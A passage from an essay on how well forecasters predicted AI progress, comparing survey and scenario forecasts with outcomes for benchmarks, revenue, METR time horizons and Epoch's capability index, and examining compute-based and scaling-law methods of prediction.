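| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 20, then 1.7 | 77% |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 | 6.5 | 58% |
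| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3 | about 1.5 | 73% |

Revenue was the only driver of AI progress in the survey, and respondents predicted it worse than any of the benchmark scores, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. The three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. One participant later scored her own answers at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

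However, ratios make the score forecasts look better than they were. A score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 62% can't be too low by more than a factor of 1.6, while revenue has no such ceiling. One alternative is to compare odds, the share of tasks a model solves divided by the share it fails. On Cybench the actual odds were 2.8 times the forecast odds (4.6 versus 1.6), a larger miss than the one for revenue. Even without converting scores to odds, the revenue forecast had a skill of about 0.66 relative to a forecast of no change, almost the same as the Cybench forecast, because revenue changed much more.

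No choice of scale is neutral. Costa compared six models' scores on two related tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A given difference on MMLU corresponded to about the same difference on MMLU-Pro when measured in the logarithm of the odds, but to about twice the difference when measured in the logarithm of the score. The survey therefore doesn't show that scores are easier to predict than revenue, but it also doesn't support the idea that they are much harder.

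The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, already above the median that respondents had forecast weeks earlier for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts, which turned out somewhat too high. The combined median was accurate because the two groups' errors offset each other.

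Some of the outcomes are uncertain as well. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score came from Epoch's, on which o3 scored only about 19%. The final RE-Bench score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores before and after that date don't measure quite the same thing.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' most dangerous capabilities. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. OpenAI also replaced its rating system in April 2025, so respondents had to forecast the company's definitions as well as its models. In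 May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to have no valid answer.

### One scenario, graded on both

AI 2027 predicted both inputs and capabilities. The AI Futures Project found that compute growth had been mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

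The group concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of its scenario's pace, giving equal weight to each category of forecast. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts gives 75%, largely because seven of them were about compute. The group graded its own forecasts, but its result for compute fits the idea that inputs are easier to forecast. The difference from the AI Digest survey is mainly in revenue, which the group predicted well and the survey's respondents didn't.

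### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is already more than twice the forecast for 2026, and it matched the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

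That score comes from solving only five of 15 problems, so its standard error is about 12 percentage points. According to a comment on the institute's post, the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. What AI could do therefore improved less than the top score did. Even so, a forecast error this large over such a short time means the experts underestimated progress, as participants in the 2022 tournament had.

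In the same survey, the experts forecast that the world's very large data centers would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year and lies near the middle of the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Because capacity changes slowly, these forecasts would make a good comparison with forecasts of test scores, but nobody can check them until 2031.

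In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

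The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The forecasts weren't wrong yet, but they left almost no room for further progress over the next seven-plus months. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. Doubling every four and a quarter months from 1.5 hours would give about 6 hours.

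The experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, but if progress continued at the pace they forecast for 2026, models would reach it in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, or they may have treated the two questions separately.

### An index that rises steadily

Averages over many tests and models can move smoothly, so individual tests and models are weak evidence that capability is unpredictable. Epoch AI built its capability index partly because single benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models as scores become near-perfect. Each model's score on the index combines at least four results from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

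The index has risen about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. In the table of records, it rose 13.9 points in 339 days, or 15 a year. A forecaster could have used the first part of that table to predict the rest. Extending the rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 gives 158.7 for March 5, 2026, almost exactly GPT-5.4 Pro's score. Starting instead from o3, released only 16 days later, gives a slower trend and a forecast of 155.5, which is three points too low. That forecast still has a skill of about 0.6 relative to a forecast of no change.

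By that standard, the index is a slow variable, at least over several months. Its steadiness is less impressive because Epoch introduced it in October 2025 and calculated the earlier scores retrospectively, so nobody was making public forecasts of it for most of the period. Its points also have no natural unit, so a forecaster can expect another 15 points next year and still not know which tasks AI systems will be able to do.

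In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that the index would reach 169 by the end of the year, 14 points above the December record, and that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours. In early March the index was within half a point of a straight line to 169, but her time horizon forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

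### How fast METR's horizon is growing

METR's time horizon does have a natural unit, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. But estimates of its doubling time differ a great deal, depending on the period and on who makes them:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 11× |
| Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for the next two years | 170 days | 20× |
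| AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), for March 2025 | 4.5 months | 40× |
| AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) | 4 to 4.5 months | 40× to 64× |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | about 290× |

After two years, the highest and lowest rates give horizons that differ by a factor of 27. Epoch's two estimates for the growth of AI computing capacity, 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year, give capacities that differ by a factor of only 1.7 over the same time. The horizon grows regularly, but forecasters disagree too much about its growth rate to treat it as a slow variable in practice. AI 2027's 80% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months.

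Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test. METR replaced its first set of tasks with a second, called Time Horizon 1.1. For seven systems that METR had measured on both, Costa found that differences in the logarithm of the horizon were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, though with so few systems this ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. At 1.2, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would appear as 5.8 months on the new ones. This change is much too small to explain an estimate of 89 days.

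Some forecasts of the horizon have done well. AI 2027 started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending the forecast's 4.5-month doubling time from March 2025 gives a little over two hours for May 2026. The actual horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, 1.4 times the forecast. The older seven-month trend gives one hour, and the actual horizon was 3.1 times that, so the forecast had a skill of about 0.7 against the trend. The change of tasks probably accounts for some of the forecast's remaining error. Few of the spending forecasts from the same years beat their trend.

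AI 2027 published a graph that showed a faster path than its model produced, as its team later found. By early 2026, the 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph. The central path had been on schedule for a year, but it reaches a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. That is very unlikely, because the horizon would have to double every six or seven weeks after May.

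### From compute to time horizons

If capability depends on compute, a good forecast of compute should provide a forecast of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a link. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

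yearly change in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run A's growth rate is λ/β times E's. (Growth rates here are changes in the logarithm.)

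Finally, suppose *F* is a power law, meaning that multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If its exponent is γ, and training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. In their data for OpenAI, the horizon and total research compute grew at nearly the same rate, which would make the multiplier about 1. With a multiplier near 1, the horizon doubles about every six months if compute grows 4-fold a year, and about once a year if compute growth slows to 2-fold.

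One estimate uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete tasks that take people a month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend continued. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

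The assumption about experiments is the most open to dispute, because it makes compute the only bottleneck in research and so rules out AI systems speeding up algorithmic progress by doing researchers' work. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. We can't infer from this small difference what would happen if AI labor grew much faster than human staff. If AI labor could replace most experiments, horizons might keep growing quickly with little new compute.

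The power law has some support. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models vary in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each group of results, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. But the researchers had to infer the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models, which were still well below the frontier in size. When they allowed for this flattening, the forecast delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

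Recent growth also fits the model poorly. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in 2024 and 2025 together. With a multiplier of 1, the horizon should also have grown about 17-fold, but a doubling time of 4.5 months implies 40-fold growth, and one of 89 days implies far more. The comparison is rough because the total includes compute used to serve customers. The horizon probably grew faster than compute because the new methods for training reasoning models produced an unusually large gain from the same compute. If so, the ratio between the growth rates of the horizon and compute isn't constant, and a forecaster who knew OpenAI's future compute exactly would still have underestimated the horizon's growth.

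Any error in OpenAI's projection also carries over into the delay estimates. The press-reported figure for OpenAI's planned spending through 2030 rose by 43% during 2026, and faster growth in compute would probably shorten the delays.

### How far a scaling law reaches

Developers have a more direct method, which is to train small models and extrapolate to a large one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far this works. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models whose training data and compute are known, and had the models solve 128 school mathematics problems many times. They then fitted a curve for the chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts:

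−log(pass rate) = *E*₀ + *C*₀ / *C*^α

*E*₀ is the error that remains however much compute *C* a developer uses, and the other term shrinks as compute grows. Schaeffer and colleagues left out the largest model's result, fitted the curve to models trained with less compute, and compared the prediction with the actual result. The predictions were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the limit was a factor of about 30.

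If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, it will grow 100-fold in just under three years. A curve fitted to today's models would then be useful for about that long, even with a perfect forecast of compute. The real limit is probably shorter, because developers change algorithms and data between generations, whereas all the Pythia models share both. The largest Pythia model also used about 23,000 times less compute than Grok 4.

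Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. This relation stayed stable across a factor of about 100,000 in compute, but it didn't predict the largest model's results any better overall. A forecaster would also still need to predict that probability for a future model from compute.

### Seven systems with both numbers

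Checking these links on frontier models requires systems whose compute and capability are both known. Costa reviewed 62 important systems released up to August 2026 and found that only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
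| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

METR horizons in the sample cover only closed models, and most developers of closed models no longer publish enough to estimate the models' compute. The newest and strongest systems are the most likely to lack figures, so the data are not missing at random. A smooth line through the seven complete cases would not show whether compute, algorithms or a change in testing produced the rise.

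The evidence on capability also comes from few sources. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record (73%). If its tasks favor skills that developers are training hard for, all 52 measurements would share that bias. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch between two versions of METR's test would take about 31 systems measured on both. Only seven were available, so a change in how fast AI improves can be hard to distinguish from a change in how METR measures it.
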